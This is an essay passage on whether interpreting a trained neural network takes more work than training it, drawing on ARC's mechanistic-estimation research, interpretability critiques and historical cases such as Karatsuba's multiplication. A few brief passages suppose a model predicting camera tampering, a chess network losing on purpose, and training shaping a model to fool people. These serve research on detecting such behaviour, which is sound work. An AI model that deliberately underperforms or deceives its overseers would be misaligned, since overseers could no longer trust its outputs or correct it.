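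Thompson writes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every interacting piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Nobody could do this in practice. People explained most of a circuit that they probably couldn't have invented, so explaining it may well have been easier for them than inventing it, even though it was much harder than running the search that produced it.

### Designers write the explanation as they build

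Engineers avoid this difficulty by accepting limits on their designs. They break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at each level. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* treats this as the main difference between search and design. Designers alternate between construction, where they put pieces together, and factorisation, where they reorganise the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description, so they develop the explanation as they build. For example, a programmer who has written a long calculation might move it into a function labelled "finds the lowest point of this curve", and can then forget the details.

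Search, which for Flint includes both evolution and machine learning, constructs solutions without factorising them into parts. Training rewards a tidy division into parts only if it also lowers the error. Flint argues that people can follow only a tiny share of all possible solutions, so a procedure that doesn't aim for those will almost always produce something else. He points out that biologists still don't fully understand trees after centuries of study, while engineers built search engines with billions of lines of code in a few years.

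Flint's example is a network that learns to sort whole numbers. It might pass every test, but the tests cover only lists up to some length and numbers up to some size. Before using it where lives depended on it, he would want to examine each layer, write down in rough code what each piece seemed to do, and combine the pieces into an algorithm he could verify. Someone who wrote a sorting program by hand would already have one.

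A designer works out the explanation while building a program, whereas a developer who trains a network postpones that work or never does it. Training looks easy compared with interpretation partly because it doesn't supply an explanation. But Flint also acknowledges that nobody knows how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, although training produces one easily, so for that task we can't compare the effort of designing a program with the effort of interpreting a network.

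The claim that search almost always yields something unreadable is also open to doubt. Most possible settings of a network don't do the task at all, so the claim should be judged by the working solutions that training tends to reach. The car detector in InceptionV1 was easy to follow even though nobody had trained the network to be readable. Developers can also train for readability, as OpenAI did with its sparse models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* mentions methods that constrain a language model's weights to correspond to a human-readable program. Such methods move some of the work of explanation back into training.

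### When no short description exists

Another argument that analysis is hard applies however the solution was found. Lillicrap and Kording think that some trained networks may have no compact description, and that people have so far needed one to understand anything. The training code, at under 100 lines, is compact enough to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording place tasks on a scale. Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, is at one end. It has 255,168 possible games, but unbeatable play needs only three rules. Go is near the other end. Even if players considered only 100 reasonable moves at each of 800 turns, there would be 10^1600 possible games. If each fact about a game ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, it would take more than 5,300 facts to narrow them to a single game. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that good play depends on a very long list of rules, and that any short selection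 from it leaves out a lot that matters.

Object recognition also seems to be near the difficult end. They report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Printed 500 to a page, these parameters would fill a 200-page book that nobody could understand by reading. They attribute this to the amount of detail in the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a red one appears in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

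A network's size doesn't reliably predict its place on the scale. A huge language model contains some small rules, such as the one for quotation marks, while nobody has fully explained some of the tiny networks in the AlgZoo collection.

Lillicrap and Kording also say it would prove them wrong if researchers developed an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, with which they could write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training a network. This test applies the standard of rebuilding by hand to a whole network, and the partial rebuild that Olah described falls well short of it.

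Even if the world's details can't be compressed, it doesn't follow that explaining a network takes more work than training it. Training requires data and computation as well as the 100 lines of code, and it has to extract those details too. A complete explanation would have to be long, but length alone doesn't determine whether writing it would take more work than training the network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems, such as the weather, which have huge numbers of components and many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of each neuron. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume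 that a large model's reasoning follows steps that people could grasp.

They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Shorter descriptions tend to leave out unusual cases, where the dangers often are.

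Few researchers hope to explain a network in a single paragraph. Olah imagined an explanation as long as the Linux kernel, and programmers work on that kernel without holding all of it in their heads. They look up the part they need and rely on short descriptions of the rest. The number of terabytes doesn't show whether a network divides into parts this way, which is the question Flint raised.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that more than a decade of interpretability research has produced almost nothing of practical value. One of their examples is a months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which the parts that researchers had identified did less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. This is a serious criticism of how the field has directed its effort, but it is less useful as evidence about relative cost. They put the investment at millions of dollars,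 and developers spend far more than that on training the largest models, so the failures don't show that a full explanation would cost more than training did.

Their alternative is to work from the top down, finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthening or suppressing them. This doesn't provide a complete account of the mechanism, but it still depends on a partial description of what happens inside the network. Lillicrap and Kording likewise accept that simplified descriptions can be useful. Temperature and pressure predict how a gas will behave without tracking its atoms, and a rough model of human eye movements might help to predict them. But they doubt that the comparison with gases extends to difficult tasks, because the cells in a brain, unlike the atoms in a gas, may each be different.

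*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) turns this kind of usefulness into a standard. Someone has reverse engineered a system if they can summarise it in a few bits and use the summary to change its behaviour in a desired way with minimal intervention. A copy of the whole system doesn't count, because it summarises nothing. Transluce's repair of the model that answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9 comes close to meeting this standard. The researchers needed to know only which activations were interfering, not how the rest of the network worked. The same summary would be little help in checking that the model never made arithmetic mistakes, because other errors could come from parts of the network that the summary leaves out.

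## The view that explaining should cost about as much as finding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, wants to explain trained networks automatically, using about as much computation as training them takes. Its executive director, Paul Christiano, argued in the dispute over checking that verification is usually easy. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the plan as a bet that every regularity in what a computation does has a good explanation, and a bet that explaining an interesting regularity is not much harder than finding it was.

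Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist. Someone who simulates billiard balls might expect them to spread evenly over the table and find that they favour one side. Someone who tests a search algorithm might expect it to work 1% of the time and find that it works 99% of the time. He writes that in essentially every such case people have eventually understood the computation well enough to predict the result approximately. Large networks are the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's language models, solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing how the model operates. Christiano thinks such a model is far more complicated than the billiard balls but not different in kind.

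Christiano puts the odds that explaining takes about as much effort as finding at "less than 50-50." He is somewhat optimistic because mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it could find the explanations too. But people did both the finding and the explaining in mathematics, and the pattern may not hold when an automated search has to explain a trained network with trillions of parameters. Christiano himself calls the idea a bold hypothesis about how the effort needed for each task grows.

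He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals require methods that explain models using little compute, work on models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that nobody could settle by running the model on samples. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

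One reader commented that this sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But ARC's bet allows the search for an explanation to be very slow, as long as finding the network was also slow.

### Searching for an explanation during training

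*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) describes why interpreting a trained network might be about as hard as finding the solution it learned. It assumes that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that can score any candidate. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, like training.

Suppose also that an explanation never needs more parameters than the network. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why it treats "happy" and "smile" as related could contain up to 175 billion numbers. No person could read an explanation that long, but a computer could search for it while searching for the network.

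The argument is simplest if training tries every possible setting. The tiny network described earlier has 100 weights, each with 16 possible values, so it has 16^100 settings. There are also 16^100 possible explanations made of 100 such numbers. If scoring an explanation takes no longer than scoring a network, trying them all takes no longer either. The searches are less certain to take equally long if they stop at the first success. If one setting in a thousand could do the task, a random search would find a working network after about a thousand tries, but good explanations of that network might be far rarer.

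A local search starts with one setting of the weights, tries small random changes and keeps those that reduce the error. The explanation then has to be updated at each step. Suppose a step changes three of the weights, which allows 16^3, or 4,096, combinations of new values. If three numbers in the explanation also have to change, there are another 4,096 combinations to try. But if thirty have to change, there are 16^30, which is more than 10^36. So ARC must also assume that the change to the explanation at each step is no larger than the change to the network.

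Real training uses gradient descent, and ARC gives no separate argument for this case. It wrote only that gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, but that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works here too. One possible obstacle is that gradient descent needs a score that improves gradually. A half-finished explanation might score no better than a wrong one, leaving the search with no improvement to follow, as in Thompson's early attempts to evolve a circuit.

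### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC itself gives a counterexample to the assumption that explanations are no larger than what they explain. The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. ARC estimates that writing down these rules takes about 200 bits. But the only explanation for some regularity on the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, and other regularities might depend on much larger patterns.

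The best-known moving pattern is the glider, a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally. Suppose an observer notices that patterns A and B appear together more often than expected. Gliders might be the cause, but they aren't part of the rules, so the observer has to discover them separately.

ARC answers that gliders can only produce a strong correlation if they are common, and in a simulation that starts from random cells they have to arise by chance. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a 5 × 5 block. If each cell starts live with probability one half, a particular glider appears at a particular position about once in 2^25 (33.6 million) tries, so a grid needs tens of millions of positions to be likely to start with one. Someone who generates random blocks and watches what they do will find a glider after about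 as many tries. The search therefore takes no more computation than running the simulation, even though the rules contain no hint of what to look for.

With this repair, the claim is that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding the network and running it. In 2022 ARC called this plausible and had no clear counterexample, but had not proved it. Gliders are also a favourable example because both the simulation and the search find them by chance. The structure in a trained network comes from a long series of adjustments, so generating random pieces of network would probably not reproduce it. This is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation during training.

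### Prime numbers and a near-counterexample

A test for prime numbers shows how explanation could have fallen behind discovery. Fermat's little theorem states that if N is prime, then a^N and a leave the same remainder when divided by N, for every whole number a. Andrew Sutherland's lecture notes show how to use this to test whether a number is prime. Dividing 2^91 by 91 leaves 37, so 91 can't be prime. Dividing 2^341 by 341 leaves 2, as it would for a prime, although 341 is 11 × 31. With a = 3, the remainder is 168 instead of 3, which shows that 341 isn't prime. But some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

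So a number can pass because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, whose factors happen to be related in the right way. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than one of those factors. Suppose mathematicians had discovered Fermat's test but had never found a quick way to tell these cases apart. They would have understood why primes pass, but they couldn't have said whether a given large number had passed because it was prime.

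ARC worries about the same difficulty in AI systems. A model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because someone is standing there, or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera. An explanation of the prediction is useful for safety only if it distinguishes these two reasons.

For primes, a small change to the test turned out to be enough. Dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves 1, while dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67. So 67² also leaves 1 (4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). When N is prime, 1 and N − 1 are the only numbers below N whose squares leave 1 when divided by N, so 561 is not prime. Repeating this check with random numbers in place of 2 quickly separates primes from Carmichael numbers, with a tiny chance of error.

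Primality is therefore not a counterexample to ARC's view. However, people found the improved test using a fact about square roots that isn't part of Fermat's theorem. At the end of its 2022 post, ARC was still asking whether a mechanical procedure could turn the original test into a correct one. An automated search for explanations would have to make such improvements without a mathematician's help.

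### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made its goal more concrete by asking what an explanation lets a computer predict. Researchers ordinarily estimate how often a network is right by running it on a sample of inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's parameters. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimate should never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

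The post illustrates this by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) has an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number. If each even case has the value +1 and each odd case −1, and S is the average of these values, then the share of even cases is (1 + S)/2.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. The values add up to 40. Dividing by 1,000 gives a sampling estimate of S = 0.04, which corresponds to an even share of 52%. This estimate assumes the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

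A mechanistic estimate starts from the reasonable assumptions that even and odd cases are about equally common and that one number's value doesn't reveal another's, since there is no apparent reason why it should. The estimate therefore starts at S = 0, and the 1,000 checked numbers change it only by their own contribution, 40 divided by 2^30, which gives an estimated share of 50.000002%. If the values are as patternless as coin tosses, this estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.0015 percentage points, while the sampling estimate will typically be wrong by about 1.6. The mechanistic estimate is then roughly 1,000 times more accurate because its assumptions are good.

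The mechanistic estimate could do much worse than sampling if its assumptions were bad. Suppose 52% of the numbers had an even number of factors. A large enough sample would show this, but the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 50% until someone gave a reason for the imbalance. Mathematicians have proved that the two cases are equally common in the long run, but ARC notes that nobody has proved that the values are uncorrelated.

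### The no-coincidence principle

ARC believes such a reason would always exist. Its no-coincidence principle, a name taken from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, holds that behaviour which would be extremely unlikely by chance has a structural explanation. One example is a reversible circuit, which rearranges strings of bits without losing any information. The 32 strings of five bits can be rearranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) ways. If a long, apparently random circuit left every string unchanged, chance would be a very poor explanation. A better one might be that the second half of the circuit undoes the first.

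ARC accepts that simple arguments from chance can be wrong. It claims only that when one fails, a better argument explains why. An unexplained regularity can't refute this, since somebody may explain it later. Researchers have therefore proposed a more precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) suggests studying it on wide networks with random weights, whose outputs are nearly independent if their activation functions average to zero.

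The principle also leaves open how long the explanation is and what it costs to find. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) addresses both with the matching sampling principle. Let θ again stand for a network's parameters, let π be an explanation of the network, and let ε set how much error is acceptable. The principle states that for each kind of network there is an estimation program that takes θ and π and meets these conditions:

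- The length of π is at most proportional to the length of θ.
- The program takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is, on average, at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- The estimate is mechanistic.

Sampling achieves the same accuracy with 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 runs when ε = 0.01. If the network answers yes about half the time, the typical error is then half a percentage point.

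An obvious way to cheat is to write the answer into π. To prevent this, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions, so that π can't list all the answers. ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical conjecture.

Two small examples show why ARC expects mechanistic estimates to keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs yes or no. A simple calculation predicts yes 50% of the time, but the true figure is 49%, and about 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The circuit may reuse some inputs in a way that creates correlations, which π can identify. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs yes for 502 of their 1,024 combinations, possibly for no deeper reason. Then π only has to specify which bits matter, and the estimation program can check all 1,024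 cases, which takes less work than 10,000 samples.

The advantage can be much larger for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so it would take about 10^18 runs of the whole system to see one disaster. Someone who knew about the three failures could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC expects trained networks to contain much more complicated structure than this.

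### What "about the same cost" means

An explanation is useless if it takes too long to find. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle adds that for every training procedure there is an explaining procedure whose running time is at most proportional to the training time. The explaining procedure follows the training run and builds up π as gradient descent builds up structure in the weights. If the two take equally long, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

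This is the most exact statement of the view that explaining takes about as much computation as finding, but "at most proportional" allows any fixed multiple. An explanation that always took 50 times as much computation as training would satisfy the principle, even though that would mean spending $5 billion to explain a network that cost $100 million to train. The principle rules out explanations whose computation keeps growing faster than that of training as networks get larger, but the actual ratio has to be determined by experiment. Christiano has said ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training.

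The explaining procedure also has access to every step of training, while the researchers described in earlier sections usually start with a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. An interpreter who saw only the weights could not explain a network scrambled this way, so ARC gives the procedure the training history too. Even if ARC is right, then, explaining a network could be much harder for someone who has no record of its training.

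### Networks with random weights

ARC's most complete result for neural networks is about untrained ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are layered networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. They drew all the weights at random and tried to estimate each network's average output over random inputs.

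A single unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise illustrates the idea. If the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a one-line formula gives the average output exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Running 10,000 random inputs through the unit would estimate that average with a typical error of about 0.006.

A full network has no such formula, so the researchers approximated one. They described the values in each layer by their cumulants, which include averages, variances, correlations between units, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and uses the weights to estimate those of each successive layer up to the output, without ever running an input through the network. Tracking more cumulants usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

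For networks with a fixed number of layers, each n units wide, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy n times faster than sampling, apart from constant factors. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a high enough required accuracy. They also tested the method on networks 256 units wide with the more common cut-off activation function, comparing its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. The best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (those between input and output), and by a factor of about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

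The algorithm did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the networks so that the output measured how often a value exceeded a high threshold, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% even for events with odds of around one in 570,000.

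These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces a public contest on the problem, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

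Random weights are the easier case because the values inside a wide random network stay close to a bell curve, so a few low-order corrections capture most of what matters. Training can make particular high-order corrections important, and there are far too many to track. The explanation π would have to include the important ones, and the explaining procedure would have to update π after every step of gradient descent. ARC compares explaining random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating π to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

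An even more important difference for this question is that a random network has no learned solution, so nobody did any work to find one. The explanation π can be empty. The result shows that deduction from the weights can beat sampling, which many people would have doubted, but it can't show how the work of explaining a network compares with the work of training it.

There is much less evidence on trained networks. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained, but it hadn't fully solved the problem. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. In its June 2026 overview, ARC wrote that its researchers don't fully understand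 any non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and called continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag." Christiano writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, including those in its AlgZoo collection.

### What an explanation of a chess network would reveal

Even if ARC succeeds, people may not understand the networks. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because it is meant to help another program make estimates. ARC wrote in 2022 that finding an explanation people can understand is probably significantly harder than finding any explanation at all.

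When a reader asked what this would mean for a chess program such as Leela Chess Zero, Christiano replied that an explanation should let us predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. Wu and colleagues describe the same prediction as a bold consequence of their conjecture. Christiano added that the estimator would also need an explanation of the opponent. If people had written the opponent by hand, people would have to write part of the explanation by hand too, which he conjectures would be not much harder than designing the program.

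The explanation should also help people find positions where the network plays badly, by identifying an assumption its success depends on and looking for positions that violate it. If the network had learned to lose on purpose in certain situations, the estimated chance of winning would drop there, but the output wouldn't include a statement that the losses were deliberate. A person couldn't learn the rules of chess from the explanation either, though Christiano thinks it might help to extract them if somebody could pose a precise question to which they were the answer.

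Such an explanation would meet the strictest of the five standards of understanding, deducing accuracy from the parameters, and would also predict behaviour. Yet someone who had it might be unable to name any feature or describe how the network chooses a move. It would not provide what Olah wanted from microscope AI, which depends on people learning from what the network has learned. ARC's bet compares an automated search with a training run, so it could succeed even if human understanding still took far more effort than either.

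Chess avoids one problem that language models raise, because its rules define every possible position, while a chatbot's inputs depend on its users. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask for homework help or relationship advice. ARC would learn such facts from samples of data and keep its analysis of the model mechanistic. It considers sampling the data safe because training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, possibly even to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time working out how to combine sampling with mechanistic analysis.

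## What the history of hard-won ideas shows

Christiano's hope that explanations can keep up with discoveries rests partly on the history of mathematics. The view that understanding a solution is easier than discovering it also draws on history. People took centuries to find some ideas that students now learn in an afternoon. If a network's learned solution resembles such an idea, training has already completed the harder step of finding it, and interpreters can expect it to be simple once they know where to look. This comparison depends on why those ideas look simple now, and it also has to account for cases in which people had a working solution for decades and couldn't explain it.

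### Ideas that look simple afterwards

The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For 47 × 62, this takes four products: 4 × 6, 4 × 2, 7 × 6 and 7 × 2. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² products, so doubling the length quadruples the work. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that no faster method existed. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov presented this as a conjecture at a Moscow seminar in 1960. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found a faster method.

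Karatsuba's method needs only three products for 47 × 62. The first two are 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 2 = 14. The third is the product of the two numbers' digit sums, (4 + 7) × (6 + 2) = 88. This is the sum of all four school products, so subtracting the first two leaves 88 − 24 − 14 = 50. That is the sum of 4 × 2 and 7 × 6, which the method never calculates separately. The answer is 24 × 100 + 50 × 10 + 14 = 2,914.

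The trick that saves one product in four also works on the two halves of a long number, then on the halves of those halves, so the savings multiply. For two numbers of 1,024 digits, the school method takes 1,048,576 single-digit products. Ten rounds of halving, with three products each, take 3^10, or 59,049, apart from a little extra work for carrying. In general, the number of products for two n-digit numbers grows roughly as n^1.585. *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962) presents the method in only two journal pages, and Wikipedia's *Karatsuba algorithm* lists faster methods from 1963 and 1971.

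Karatsuba later guessed that Kolmogorov had reasoned from history that people had multiplied for thousands of years, so someone would surely have found a better method if one existed. But few of them seem to have looked for one, and when Karatsuba did, as a student, he found one in a week. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, the computer scientist Leonid Levin takes the episode as an impressive sign that common sense is unreliable in judging how hard a computational problem is. Kolmogorov himself had been urging colleagues to prove their beliefs about hardness, because he was unhappy with a claim by Sergey Yablonsky that rested on only one type of algorithm. People's guesses about how hard it is to explain a network are no better founded.

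Natural selection is the best-known idea of this kind. Individuals of a species differ, their offspring inherit many of the differences, and more are born than can survive, so traits that help survival become more common. Charles Darwin began his notebooks on the subject in 1837 and reached the main idea the following year, but published it only in 1858, after Alfred Russel Wallace had reached it too. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley later recalled thinking, when he first understood the idea, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!"

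Yet Huxley still thought the case for natural selection would remain incomplete until breeders could produce, from a single stock, varieties that were infertile with each other. Darwin didn't know how inheritance works, and biologists only combined natural selection with genetics in the first half of the twentieth century. The idea that struck Huxley as obvious was a small part of the explanation biologists have today.

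### How old the tricks of deep learning are

Training neural networks also depends on ideas that look easy in retrospect. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes several.

One hard-won idea concerns the size of the random weights that a network starts with. Suppose each unit multiplies 100 inputs of typical size 1 by random positive and negative weights of typical size 1, then adds the results. Many of the terms cancel, but the sum still has a typical size of √100, or 10. The next layer produces numbers of about 100, and by the tenth layer they reach about 10 billion. A beginner's program may crash because the numbers are too large. Dividing all the initial weights by 10 keeps the sums near 1.

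Another hard-won idea concerns the function that each unit applies to its sum. Researchers used to favour the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4. Gradient descent multiplies the slopes of successive layers to find how an early weight affects the error, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink that signal by a factor of more than a million. The rectified linear unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so it does not shrink the signal for those inputs.

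Scaled initial weights were invented earlier than the supplement's date of six decades after 1943, the year Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed artificial neural networks. In 1989, 46 years after that proposal, Yann LeCun and colleagues published a paper on reading handwritten postcodes in which they drew initial weights from a range that shrank as a unit's number of inputs grew. In 1998 the chapter *Efficient BackProp* gave the rule of dividing by the square root of the number of inputs, and in 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published their influential analysis of how to initialize weights.

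The rectified linear unit also took decades to spread. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a layered network for vision in 1969, but it became common only around 2010 and 2011, when experiments by several groups showed that deep networks trained better with it.

The supplement also describes taking larger steps when small gradients keep pointing the same way, which to its authors' knowledge Geoffrey Hinton first proposed in 2012. Robert Jacobs had published a rule of this kind in 1988, and Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published another in 1993.

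Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient for every layer by working backwards from the output, has a similar history. The supplement dates the use of calculus to adjust a network's parameters to 1962, but Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff were already following the slope of the squared error in a single-layer system in 1960. It dates the use of calculus with several layers to 1967, which is when Shun'ichi Amari extended the approach. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient backwards calculation in 1970, in a thesis that wasn't about neural networks, and a paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.

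In several of these cases, researchers had the idea decades before the field knew it mattered. Computers were slow and data was scarce, so nobody could easily show that a rectified linear unit was better than the alternatives. People who interpret networks have a similar problem. A correct guess about what a group of neurons does may look no better than several wrong ones until someone finds a test that distinguishes it from them.

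### Why they look simple

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), he gave students a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group saw only the background. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, and asked how likely it had been beforehand.

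Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory likewise rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, or to guess how students who didn't know it had answered. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates of its probability, and they were largely unaware of this effect.

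Elizabeth Newton studied a related error in her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. She asked some people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs while others tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. A tapper hears the melody in their head along with the taps, and finds it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

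These errors distort the comparison in opposite directions. Once we know Karatsuba's trick, we underestimate how hard it was to find. A teacher who has known it for years may also underestimate how much a newcomer has to work out, which is part of the difficulty of explaining it. How simple an idea seems now is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was to find or is to explain. The tapping study is only a rough parallel for interpretability, though, because Newton's listeners never heard the melody, while people studying a network can see all of its weights.

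Some old ideas have become easier to understand because people worked on them. In *Research Debt* (2017), Olah and Shan Carter write that most ideas start out rough and become far easier once people find good analogies, language and ways of thinking about them. When a field skips this work, it builds up what they call research debt, and every newcomer has to struggle with poor explanations and bad notation.

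The physicist James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 20 equations in an 1865 paper. About twenty years later, Oliver Heaviside condensed them into the four that students learn today.

Olah and Carter point out that explaining an idea well takes the author extra work but saves every reader the effort of deciphering a bad explanation. If 100 extra hours of writing save each of 1,000 readers five hours, the field gains 4,900 hours. They also warn that refining an idea can take as much effort and deep understanding as discovering it. This is a judgement from experience, and they offer no measurements. If it is right, explaining an idea well can take people about as much effort as finding it, even when the finder already understood it.

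In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a field can go decades without finding a solution that looks obvious in hindsight, however important the problem is. They argue that developers therefore shouldn't rely on finding a simple, robust solution before they build superintelligent AI. Likewise, even if every trained network had a simple explanation, researchers might not find it before someone needed it.

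### What inventors supply and training does not

Karatsuba knew why his method worked before anyone else used it. He could explain the third product to Kolmogorov, and teachers have since found clearer ways to present it. Darwin gave the reasons for his idea in a long book. In such cases, at least part of the explanation existed by the time the solution did, and people then had to communicate and improve it.

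A trained network comes with nobody to explain its method. Suppose a network learned to multiply long numbers with Karatsuba's method. When it multiplied 47 by 62, the sums and products would be present somewhere in its calculations, but nothing would label one of them as (4 + 7) × (6 + 2) or show why it was useful. A researcher who already knew the method might recognise it quickly. One who didn't would have a working example to study, but would still have to discover the trick.

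There is also a selection effect, because students mostly meet ideas that somebody managed to simplify, while those that stayed complicated disappear from view or survive among a few specialists. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry in mathematics, survived despite staying complicated. Roughly 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in hundreds of articles totaling about 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith had to fill a serious gap with two volumes published in 2004. Very few people know the whole argument, even though human authors wrote and explained every part of it.

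We can't use the famous cases to estimate how often a newly found solution turns out to be simple. That would require a list of solutions made at the time people found them, including the ones that never became easy. As far as anyone can tell from written history, no such list exists.

### Solutions that worked before anyone could explain them

Cases in which the solution came first are closer to a trained network. Thompson's evolved circuit is one, and there are much older ones.

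Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. People at the time could follow these steps because seventeenth-century experiments had taught them about air pressure, but they had no theory of how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of this in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and Rudolf Clausius reconciled it with the conservation of energy in 1850.

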